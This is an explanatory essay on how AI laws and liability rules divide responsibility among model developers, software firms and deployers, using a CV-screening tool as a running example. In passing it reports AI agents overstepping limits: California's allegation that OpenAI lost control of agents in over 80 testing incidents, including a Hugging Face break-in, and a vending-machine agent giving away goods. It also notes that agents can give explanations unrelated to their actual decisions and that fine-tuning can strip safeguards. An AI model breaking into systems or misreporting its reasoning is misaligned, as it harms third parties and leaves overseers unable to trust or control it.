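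The difference is greatest for the employer that pastes 400 CVs into a general chatbot. In Europe it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. Colorado's Act excludes chatbots that provide information to consumers, but only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms prohibit that use. An employer that asks for the best 30 candidates presumably intends the chatbot for such a decision, so it would have a deployer's duties. It would have to give notice, explain rejections and offer human review, which it could do without inspecting the model. But under this lighter treatment, nobody would have to check beforehand whether the chatbot ranks candidates fairly.

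### Unfinished rules before a January start

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The office published a first draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. No final rules were apparent by early December. The Act sets its start date without conditions, although Davis Polk writes that the date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date on 20 November.

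Business groups asked for more time at the hearing. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted at least 12 months after the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a commitment that is not binding. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, pressed for stronger rules.

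The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That can happen, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. It makes sense for the employer to produce the recruiter's notes, since the applicant has no access to them.

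### Whether deployers can do what the law requires

Critics often object that many deployers lack the skill and information to carry out their duties. The 2024 Act partly addressed this by exempting many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from risk programmes and impact assessments. The 2026 Act has no exemption for small organisations and, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, also applies to nonprofits, so a charity that uses a CV tool to fill one post must comply.

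Most of the remaining duties require little technical skill. A charity can post a notice, send a letter and ask a trained manager to reread a CV. The harder duty is to give the reviewer enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. If the tool relies on a large language model, even the software firm may be unable to identify them reliably.

The objection about information is stronger. According to Crenshaw, the October draft would make deployers name the sources of the personal data used, including specific data brokers, and would presume that they know where their suppliers got it. If an applicant asked for data that the deployer did not hold, the deployer would have 15 days to provide a list of every third party that did. Crenshaw argues that this is sometimes impossible for a firm with many suppliers, and proposes that deployers name only categories of sources.

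Supporters can reply that the Act makes developers provide the information deployers need for their explanations, and requires deployers to reveal only what they have been given about the data. The August draft would also require a firm that builds one decision tool into another to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. These provisions should work reasonably well between the software firm and the employer, but they may fail when the software firm builds on a general language model. The company that trained the model will usually have no documentation duties if it does not market the model for such decisions, so the software firm may have nothing to pass on.

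California is introducing its own regulations on automated decisions on the same day and has gone further to spare small firms. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the regulations apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. They also cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. These limits reduce the burden, but an unfair rejection harms an applicant just as much when the employer is small.

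### Five hundred employers and one tool

Another objection is that thousands of deployers must repeat work that one developer could do once. Suppose 500 employers rent the same CV tool and each spends 40 hours a year on an impact assessment. Together they would spend 20,000 hours, much of it examining the same software. The 2024 Act reduced this duplication by making developers supply material for the assessments. The 2026 Act avoids it by requiring no assessments from anyone, so the developer does not have to test the tool once for all 500 employers either.

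Supporters of duties on deployers can answer that an employer that can be sued for discrimination has reason to choose a tool with good test results, so the software firm may test once to win all 500 customers. This works only if employers fear being sued and can tell good testing from marketing. Large employers may manage both, but small ones often will not. New York City instead requires a bias audit before employers use certain hiring tools. Developers may also do less if only their customers have legal duties, and in one economic model, rules on deployers alone reduce safety.

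The developer cannot do all of this work, because only each employer knows whom its cut-off excluded. The objection is therefore a good reason to give the shared testing to the developer, but it does little to justify excusing employers from checking their own results.

### Dangers without a deployer

Duties on deployers give little protection against someone who downloads a model to help build a weapon, because that person is already willing to break the law. These duties would not have prevented OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 either, since no customer had deployed the models involved. Ng's comparison with an electric motor fails here because an AI model can break into a website while its developer is still testing it.

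The usual reply is that those dangers should be regulated separately, through duties on frontier developers, while rules on use cover decisions about jobs, loans and housing. California has had a law on frontier developers, SB 53, in force since January 2026, and its regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

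## The case for relying on existing law and liability

An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex breaks discrimination law, whether a recruiter or a CV-screening tool ranked her too low. Opponents of new AI duties use cases like this to argue that general law already covers most of the harm AI does. They also argue that the prospect of paying damages gives every firm in the supply chain a reason to prevent harm.

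### Fill the gaps first

The fullest official version of this argument is the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, delivered to the Australian government on 10 December 2025. It recommends that each regulator carry out a "gap analysis" in its own field to establish how people use AI, how much risk this adds, and whether current law, with better guidance and enforcement, can deal with that risk. If not, the government should amend the law or pass a new one that applies whatever technology is involved. Rules specific to AI would be a last resort, for harms that neither step can adequately address.

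The Commission argues that few of AI's risks are wholly new, and that AI mostly makes old harms, such as fraud, cheaper and more common. A law against the harm itself stays relevant when the technology changes. A law about AI leaves a loophole for anyone who does the same damage by other means, and it can discourage firms from adopting a new tool that is no more dangerous than the old one. The Commission accepts that technology-neutral rules sometimes fail. For example, Australia regulates the design of imported vehicles directly because general law would not protect people well enough from defective cars.

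| Gap | Preferred response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm or makes a rare one common | A new law against the harm, however someone causes it | Australia's 2024 offence of sharing sexual images without consent, whether real or fake |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Clarify the law | Uncertainty about who counts as the "manufacturer" of an AI product |
| A law applies, but AI makes breaches more likely | Stronger enforcement or higher penalties | Fraud |
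| AI makes it hard to establish who is liable | Depends on the field of law | A system whose workings nobody can explain |

A legislature that relies on existing law still has to decide how to divide responsibility, as the entry on manufacturers shows. An Australian Treasury review found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law might need amending to make clear what businesses across the AI supply chain owe consumers. For the CV tool, the legislature would have to decide whether the manufacturer is the model's developer, the software firm or both.

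The Commission thought the ten guardrails were good voluntary guidance but objected to making them compulsory. It said the proposal took too little account of existing regulation, could treat common tools such as ChatGPT as inherently high-risk, and regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, instead of outcomes. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a ban on discrimination does not help a job applicant who never learns why she was rejected, whereas testing a hiring tool on pairs of CVs could reveal the bias before anyone applies.

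### Where the A$116 billion comes from

The Commission estimates that AI will probably add at least A$116 billion to Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) over the next decade, and warns that badly designed regulation could reduce that gain. The estimate adapts work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, changing two of his assumptions, and uses multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together.

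| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks for which firms adopt AI | 20% of tasks exposed to AI × 70% profitable | 14% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | Average of 21.5% and 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Gain in multifactor productivity | 14% × 16.4% | 2.3% |
| Gain in labour productivity | 2.3% ÷ 0.53, labour's share of income | 4.3% |
| Extra GDP | About 4.3% of A$2.67 trillion | A$116 billion |

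The gain is 21.5% if AI saves both labour and capital, and 11.4% if it saves only labour. Acemoglu's own figure for multifactor productivity was 0.53%, less than a quarter of the Commission's. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about adoption. Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of exposed tasks, while the Commission assumed 70% because computing costs are falling and firms can rent ready-made tools. Estimates from other studies range from 0.5% to 13%, and the Commission stresses the uncertainty.

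The A$116 billion is an estimate of everything AI might contribute, so it does not measure what the guardrails would have cost. The Commission says it could not directly estimate the effect of reforming AI regulation. By the same arithmetic, the estimate would fall by about A$12 billion if the guardrails reduced profitable adoption from 70% to 63% of exposed tasks, and rise by the same amount if they made people trust AI more and adoption rose to 77%.

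The Commission used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as evidence that regulation can do damage. Studies it cites found that technology venture investment in the EU fell by 24% relative to the United States, and that the number of new apps entering the world market halved. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may since have adapted. The findings justify caution about compliance costs, but they are a poor guide to the effects of a law limited to high-risk AI, because the GDPR covers nearly every firm that handles personal data.

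### The National AI Plan and the critics

The Australian Government had already moved in the Commission's direction. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of its National AI Plan, was published in December 2025. It uses established law as the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator in charge of its own field. It does not mention the mandatory guardrails. Businesses instead received six voluntary practices, which officials had condensed from an earlier voluntary version of the guardrails. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test new systems and advise regulators, and promised further laws if they proved necessary.

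The Commission's interim report recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the gap analyses were complete. Several organisations opposed the pause in their replies in September 2025. In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Law Council of Australia supported the analyses and agreed that AI-specific rules should be a last resort, but opposed the pause because the technology was changing so quickly and businesses across the economy were adopting it. These positions are hard to reconcile, because nobody can know that AI-specific rules are needed as a last resort before examining the alternatives.

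The Human Technology Institute proposed a faster analysis to avoid this difficulty. In the institute's reply, *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) argued that reviewing all Australian law would be a "Herculean task" and unnecessary. They said the government could quickly check the areas of greatest risk while drafting the guardrails as a framework law. The Commission answered that it would remain unclear how guardrails designed without the analyses would fit with other regulation. Both sides claimed to offer businesses certainty. The Commission feared years of argument over untested rules, while the institute said firms were already delaying investment because they did not know what rules were coming.

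Davis and colleagues also criticised the Commission for estimating AI's benefits but not its harms. They noted that scams cost Australians more than A$2 billion in 2024, and suggested that AI might be adding around A$500 million a year. They also cited Robodebt, an automated government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The government expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it led to A$2.4 billion in payouts. However, Robodebt used a crude formula, and the institute accepts that it was not AI. A law limited to AI might have missed it, which supports the Commission's preference for technology-neutral rules, but the case also shows how costly weak safeguards can be.

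The nonprofit Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) made the more basic criticism that the Commission's advice would read the same if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. Regulators can analyse gaps in transport law because a vehicle has a known purpose and does not unpredictably acquire new abilities. The most advanced AI systems can serve many purposes and may improve very quickly, and even their developers do not fully understand them. A gap analysis of such a system could be out of date before the regulator finished it.

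The Gradient Institute wanted a national body with the scientific skill to advise the government, not necessarily broad mandatory rules straight away. The AI Safety Institute partly meets that request. Within a year of the National AI Plan, the government had also announced six mandatory duties for frontier companies. It therefore no longer relies solely on existing law for the most capable models, though it mostly still does for products such as CV tools.

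### How liability divides responsibility

Liability law can apply to developers and deployers without listing their tasks. In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, whether it took reasonable precautions, and whether its failure to do so caused the damage. The more serious the danger and the easier the precaution, the more the court will expect. A software firm that never checked whether reversing the order of two CVs changed the result would find that omission hard to defend, because the test is easy to run and the fault is well known. A court would not blame the firm for a cut-off that the employer chose.

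Existing liability law divides responsibility through a series of claims. The injured person sues whichever firm is easiest to identify, and that firm can then seek a contribution from its supplier. Legislatures therefore do not have to predict how future supply chains will be arranged. However, firms learn exactly what the law expected of them only after a judgment, and until then they may spend too much or too little on safety.

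A firm does not escape liability because the AI system it uses is unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. The paper cites the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

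### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive is due to apply, through national laws in each member state, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

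The Directive also sets out whom the injured person can sue.

| Situation | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| In every case | The manufacturer, and the maker of any defective component that the manufacturer built in |
| Another firm has substantially modified the product | That firm, as if it were the manufacturer |
| The manufacturer is outside the EU | Also the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative |
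| There is no importer or representative in the EU | The company that stores, packs and ships the product |
| The injured person cannot identify any of these in the EU | A distributor that does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked, and some online marketplaces |

Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool that reads medical scans, and a fault in the model makes the tool miss a tumour. The patient could sue the software firm as manufacturer and probably the model's developer as the maker of a component. Either could have to pay the full damages and then seek a share from the other. This protects the patient better than Colorado's rule of dividing damages by fault, because if one firm is bankrupt, the patient can still recover the full amount from the other. The hospital is not on the list of liable parties unless it substantially modified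 the tool, so a claim against it would depend on national negligence law.

The Directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it was defective.

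None of this would help the rejected job applicant, because the Directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or a lost salary. The AI Liability Directive, a companion measure that the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have covered such cases. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's failure to meet its duties had caused the AI system's output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Applicants who sue an employer over a CV tool must therefore rely on ordinary national rules of evidence and existing discrimination law.

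### When a supplier answers for its customer's decision

American courts are deciding how far up the supply chain existing law applies. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday, although only a supplier, had acted as the employers' agent. If he wins this argument at trial, a supplier that takes over part of an employer's screening could be liable under laws written for employers, without any statute that mentions AI developers.

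The June 2026 ruling on California's anti-discrimination laws could widen the reach of the case against Workday. The judge relied on the company being headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On this reasoning, a supplier may face claims under its home state's law over job applicants rejected by customers elsewhere.

Workday argues that its customers control its hiring tools. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company told the court that it was a software vendor and had made none of the challenged decisions. It said that two companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chose whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It asked the judge not to let applicants sue as a class and to break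 up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim.

These filings show how a complicated supply chain can defeat a collective claim even if discrimination took place. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If each organisation's settings matter, applicants may have to prove their cases separately, which few people could afford to do over a single lost job. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the group, and it may be right.

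Other plaintiffs are suing chatbot developers under general law. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. These suits show that lawyers can frame AI harms as claims under existing law, but they do not yet show that courts will accept those claims.

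### California v. OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in tests whether existing law covers a danger that arose before any customer had used the model. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which deals with interference with a community's shared rights. Both laws apply to businesses of every kind.

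California alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). It calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

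The case is good evidence that general law can cover conduct that more specific rules may not, since the break-in might not have counted as a reportable incident under a frontier law like the one in Illinois. It also shows that a state need not wait for an injured customer to sue. The penalties the state seeks are less impressive, at $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though it might count many more violations if, for example, it looked at how often OpenAI had misled people. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices, which could matter far more than the penalties.

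### How contracts move the risk

Courts decide who is liable to the injured person, but contracts between the firms often determine which of them finally bears the cost. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that the CV tool will work as its manual describes. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a particular kind of claim. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other, whatever went wrong.

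Suppose an employer pays $20,000 a year for the CV tool, and the contract caps the software firm's liability at one year's fees. A court finds that the tool discriminated and orders the employer to pay applicants $500,000. Even if the software firm caused the fault and broke its warranty, the employer could recover only $20,000 of that. If the employer had negotiated an uncapped indemnity for discrimination claims, the software firm would bear the whole cost, so it would have much more reason to test its tool.

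Contracts can put the risk on whichever firm can manage it most cheaply, and a supplier confident in its tests can offer an indemnity to win customers. But a large supplier can also use its standard terms to leave the risk with a small employer that can't check the model. Contracts are also harder to negotiate when it is unclear who would be liable. MYOB, an accounting software company, told the Productivity Commission that it wanted to know where legal responsibility was likely to sit in the AI supply chain.

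Legislatures have set some limits on shifting liability by contract. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, and Colorado will void some clauses that shift the cost of discrimination between a developer and a deployer. Neither rule gives a small employer a general right to better contract terms.

### The effort to block state AI laws

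In the United States, the preference for fewer AI-specific rules has become a dispute about who may write them, in particular whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed the provision. Congress passed the defence bill without it.

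President Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not repeal state laws, so it has affected states mainly through pressure on their funding and through lawsuits, such as xAI's suit against Colorado, which the Justice Department has supported. In early December 2026, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois still stood, and the bipartisan draft bill in Congress would apply their approach nationally.

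Companies reasonably object to following different rules in each state. But federal pre-emption is consistent with relying on existing law only if it leaves general state law in force. American law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices comes largely from the states. If Congress stopped states from applying those laws to AI, it could block suits like California's and remove the protection that is supposed to make new duties unnecessary.

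### Proof, money and delay

Liability works badly if the injured person, such as a rejected applicant, cannot prove which firm caused the harm. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, told the Productivity Commission that the complexity and opacity of AI supply chains make existing laws extremely difficult to apply. The Commission replied that liability problems differ between fields, and that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some and insufficient in others.

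A more direct remedy is for a legislature to presume that whoever makes a decision with AI is liable for it, as the Human Technology Institute proposes, or to presume a defect, as the EU does. Courts can also order firms to hand over documents, but a firm cannot hand over a log it never kept, so a duty to keep records would make liability work better. The EU's Directive also links preventive duties to liability by presuming a defect if a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The choice between preventive duties and liability is therefore less stark than it appears in the debate.

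A presumption does not help if the defendant cannot pay. A developer with $200 million in assets whose model contributes to $5 billion in damage could pay at most 4% of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to spend money on prevention. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, as it does for car accidents, and an insurer might demand safety tests before offering cover. However, insurers have little experience to help them price rare AI disasters, and Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without workable insurance could deter firms from using AI agents at all. Catastrophes like those in the Illinois Act probably meet the Productivity Commission's own test for specific rules, because no payment after the event would be an adequate remedy.

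Courts are also slow. Blycha and colleagues, who propose an official registry and automated legal controls for AI agents, argue that agents act faster than legal processes can respond. Their proposal gives them a reason to stress the problem, but two cases support their argument. Australia's government agreed to the latest Robodebt settlement in September 2025, more than five years after it abandoned the scheme. Mobley sued in 2023, and in November 2026 the parties were still arguing about who could join the case.

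Supporters of existing law can fairly answer that firms do not wait for a judgment before changing their behaviour, and a regulator can act sooner than a private claimant. California, for example, sued OpenAI four months after the break-in. But filing quickly does not settle what the law requires, and AI products change while courts deliberate. By the time a court decides whether a hiring tool discriminated, its makers may have replaced the underlying model several times, and the ruling may be a poor guide to the tool employers are then using.

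## Who can see and control the risks

Supporters of all four positions say responsibility should lie with whoever can foresee a harm and act to prevent it. They disagree partly because, as in the CV example, each organisation in the chain has only some of the necessary knowledge and control.

### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of a firm's view along the chain its "accountability horizon". A firm knows its direct suppliers and customers because it has contracts with them, but it may know little about organisations even one or two steps further away. They found that companies selling AI over the internet made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended to do with it. Some customers then resell what they buy, as when one firm repackaged Amazon's face recognition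 in exam-monitoring software for universities. Firms also keep changing their components and suppliers, so knowledge of the chain soon goes out of date.

In the CV example, the model's developer and the employer both know which software firm is involved. But the developer may not know who the employer is, and the employer may not know which company sold the firm the past hiring decisions used for fine-tuning.

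*AI Supply Chains* expresses the same idea as a diagram in which each model or dataset is a point and each dependency is an arrow. A firm that can see only a certain number of steps back will miss any connection between components beyond that limit. Suppose the software firm buys a set of old CVs to test its tool, and the language model's developer trained the model on the same set. The tool may do well in the test because the model has seen the CVs before, and the software firm will not know that the result overstates how well the tool works.

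How far a firm can see along the supply chain depends partly on law and contracts, which may include duties to pass on information or confidentiality clauses that restrict it. Outsiders cannot easily find out what firms keep private. Cen and colleagues searched thousands of public documents and still describe the relationships between AI companies as sparsely documented.

### Explanations that lose accuracy

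Even if every firm shares what it knows, the information can become less accurate as it passes from one firm to the next. *AI Supply Chains* tested this with a hiring tool that depends on other firms' models. Each firm can examine only its own model, so the last firm has to combine its explanation with those it receives.

Suppose one firm estimates that an extra year of experience raises a candidate's skills score by 2 points. The toolmaker estimates that each skills point raises the final score by 3, and concludes that the extra year adds 6 points to it. If four firms in a row each overestimate their part by 10%, the combined figure will be 46% too high.

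The researchers proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of models in the chain. Their upper limit on the average squared error is the first firm's error multiplied by a constant once for each handover, plus the errors made along the way. If the constant were 2, a chain of five models could multiply the original error by 16.

They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data that described each person by 12 numbers. They arranged the networks in chains of different lengths, with different numbers of suppliers at each step. In each of 50 trials, they explained the results for 100 inputs, once with access to the whole system and once by combining the separate explanations. The two explanations differed more when the chain was longer and when each step had more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had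 to change more to reverse the decision.

The simulations are good evidence that accuracy can fall, but not of how far it would fall in a commercial product. They covered estimates of how small changes in an input affect a score, not the written reasons an employer might give. The toolmaker could avoid much of the problem by sending hundreds or thousands of test queries to its supplier's model. The researchers assumed firms would not normally pay for this, but an auditor checking a sample of decisions might.

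The result matters for laws that give applicants a right to an explanation, because an employer could in good faith pass on everything its suppliers told it and still mislead the applicant.

### Instructions that no firm sees in full

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's request. The model's developer may write one layer and the software firm another. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues point out in *Position is Power* (2025) that the developer, the firm and the user each usually see only their own contribution, so there may be nobody who knows all the instructions behind an answer.

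Researchers tested six commercial models from 2024, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to see whether it matters where a piece of information appears. They told each model, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that it was talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians or trade union members. They then asked the model to describe each of the 50 groups and used software to score how negative the descriptions were.

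For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions given to different audiences, then averaged these gaps. The average was larger with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335. It was 0.127 for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4o mini.

Where the information appeared also affected decisions. In 40 scenarios, the models ranked four cases by priority for something scarce, such as an organ transplant. In one example, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro that the person asking was Black. Moving this fact from the user's message to the system prompt swapped the model's second and third choices, although the fact did not describe the patients.

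These models are now old, and the researchers varied where one fact appeared instead of combining several firms' real instructions. They also could not see the developers' own system prompts. The study therefore shows that hidden instructions can change results, but not how often different firms' instructions conflict. A software firm that tests its CV tool thoroughly could still get different results later if the model's developer rewrote its own system prompt.

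### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they tell the public about their most important models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

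| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Products and customers that rely on the model | 29% |
| Risks and how the developer evaluated them | 32% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for use by downstream firms | 75% |

Much of the fall since 2024 may come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used for training, but no longer did so in 2025.

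Four of the 13 companies published the results of pre-release risk evaluations when they released their model. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so a software firm could not rule out the fault in the old CVs example. The index came out shortly before California's frontier law took effect and before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so risk disclosure may have improved since.

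The index measures what companies publish, and a developer may know much more than that. But some developers lack information about downstream use. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lacked key information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what purposes. Writer still scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%. A developer can get credit for admitting that it lacks information and naming the party that has it, so a high score does not always mean the developer knows how people use its model.

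### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a developer cannot make a model safe against misuse because the model lacks information about how it is being used. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may read like any other urgent message from work. The danger is in the linked page, which the criminal does not have to show the model. The developer could not stop the model from writing such emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

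They therefore want most defences placed where the harm would occur, such as in email filters. They also think a model's host can find misuse more easily afterwards than the model can during a conversation, because a pattern across hundreds of requests reveals more than a single request. They accept a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents.

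*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about law. The uses of a general-purpose model have so little in common that a rule covering all of them can refer only to technical features, such as size or computing power. These features are poor predictors of harm, so the rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper argues for regulating uses and their effects instead.

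The argument is convincing for harms that depend on context, such as an employer's cut-off. It is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a deployer may be unable to discover them. If a customer asks for help with a weapon and the model refuses, the customer learns nothing about what the model could do without its safeguards. The developer can find out by testing a version from before it added the safeguards.

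Developers appear to have found such abilities. Wan and colleagues report that several companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough to release their models. This evidence rests on the companies' own judgement, but it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 suggestion that language models added little to the information already available online. OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 are stronger evidence that some dangers appear where no deployer can see them, because both involved models or agents that no customer was using.

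Outside experts can also find dangerous abilities if the developer gives them access. Five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index named outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. The developer's main advantage is therefore that it controls access before release. If it publishes the weights, anyone with the skill and computing power can look for dangerous abilities, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

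The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support testing models for new offensive abilities so that others have time to prepare, if independent experts lead the work. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its use, and that the right place must be decided for each risk.

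### Fine-tuning and downloadable weights

A developer's tests apply only to the version it tested. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can weaken safeguards that worked before.

*AI Supply Chains* provides indirect evidence from a study of fairness. It examined what happened when a firm fine-tuned a model whose predictions met a fairness standard, such as not depending on a person's sex. Fine-tuning could undo the fairness, but doing so made the downstream firm's other aims harder to meet. A developer's choices can therefore restrict what later firms achieve without guaranteeing that its own standard survives. The study did not test whether models refuse dangerous requests, so it cannot show how easily those safeguards fail. It does show that a regulator should not assume a modified model has kept the original's good properties.

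The firm that fine-tunes a model is best placed to check the result, because it may be the only one that has the modified version. If the firm fine-tunes the model on the developer's computers, the developer can also check the training data, test the modified model and refuse to run it. The developer can't do any of this once the firm has downloaded the weights.

A developer's last chance to prevent misuse of a downloadable model is before publishing the weights. The developer can test how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning, but it should assume that someone will eventually remove them. If the model would be too dangerous without them, the only reliable precaution is to keep the weights private.

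Controls on closed models may also delay the spread of dangerous abilities for only a limited time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that downloadable models trail the best closed ones in general ability by about four months on average. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. The gap could be shorter or longer for a particular dangerous ability. During that time, others could prepare defences that do not depend on the developer's control of its model.

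### Responsibility for AI agents

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, its tools, its instructions and the people it deals with, so a firm may test its own part properly and still miss a fault in the whole system.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later used better models and added more oversight, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

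Anthropic had made the model and watched the system work, but in this small vending machine test, success with users in one office did not predict what would happen with users in the other. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing knowledge gaps between the model's developer, the firm that builds the system and the deployer.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using an agent may not know about a risk. The supplier may keep it secret, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when different firms' components work together. A duty to share information helps when a supplier is keeping a risk secret, but not when nobody has found the risk yet.

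Suppose an employer uses a software firm's agent to fill a vacancy. The agent uses an outside search service, confuses a candidate with someone of the same name who has a criminal record, and sends a rejection. The model's developer could have made the model better at noticing the confusion. The software firm could have blocked the search service or required the agent to check a second source. The employer could have insisted that a recruiter approve every rejection. Any of these precautions might have prevented the harm, but only the software firm or the employer is likely to have a record of what the agent did.

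Such records matter because an agent's own account may be unreliable. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model can give a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it reached its decision. A log of the searches and messages would be better evidence.

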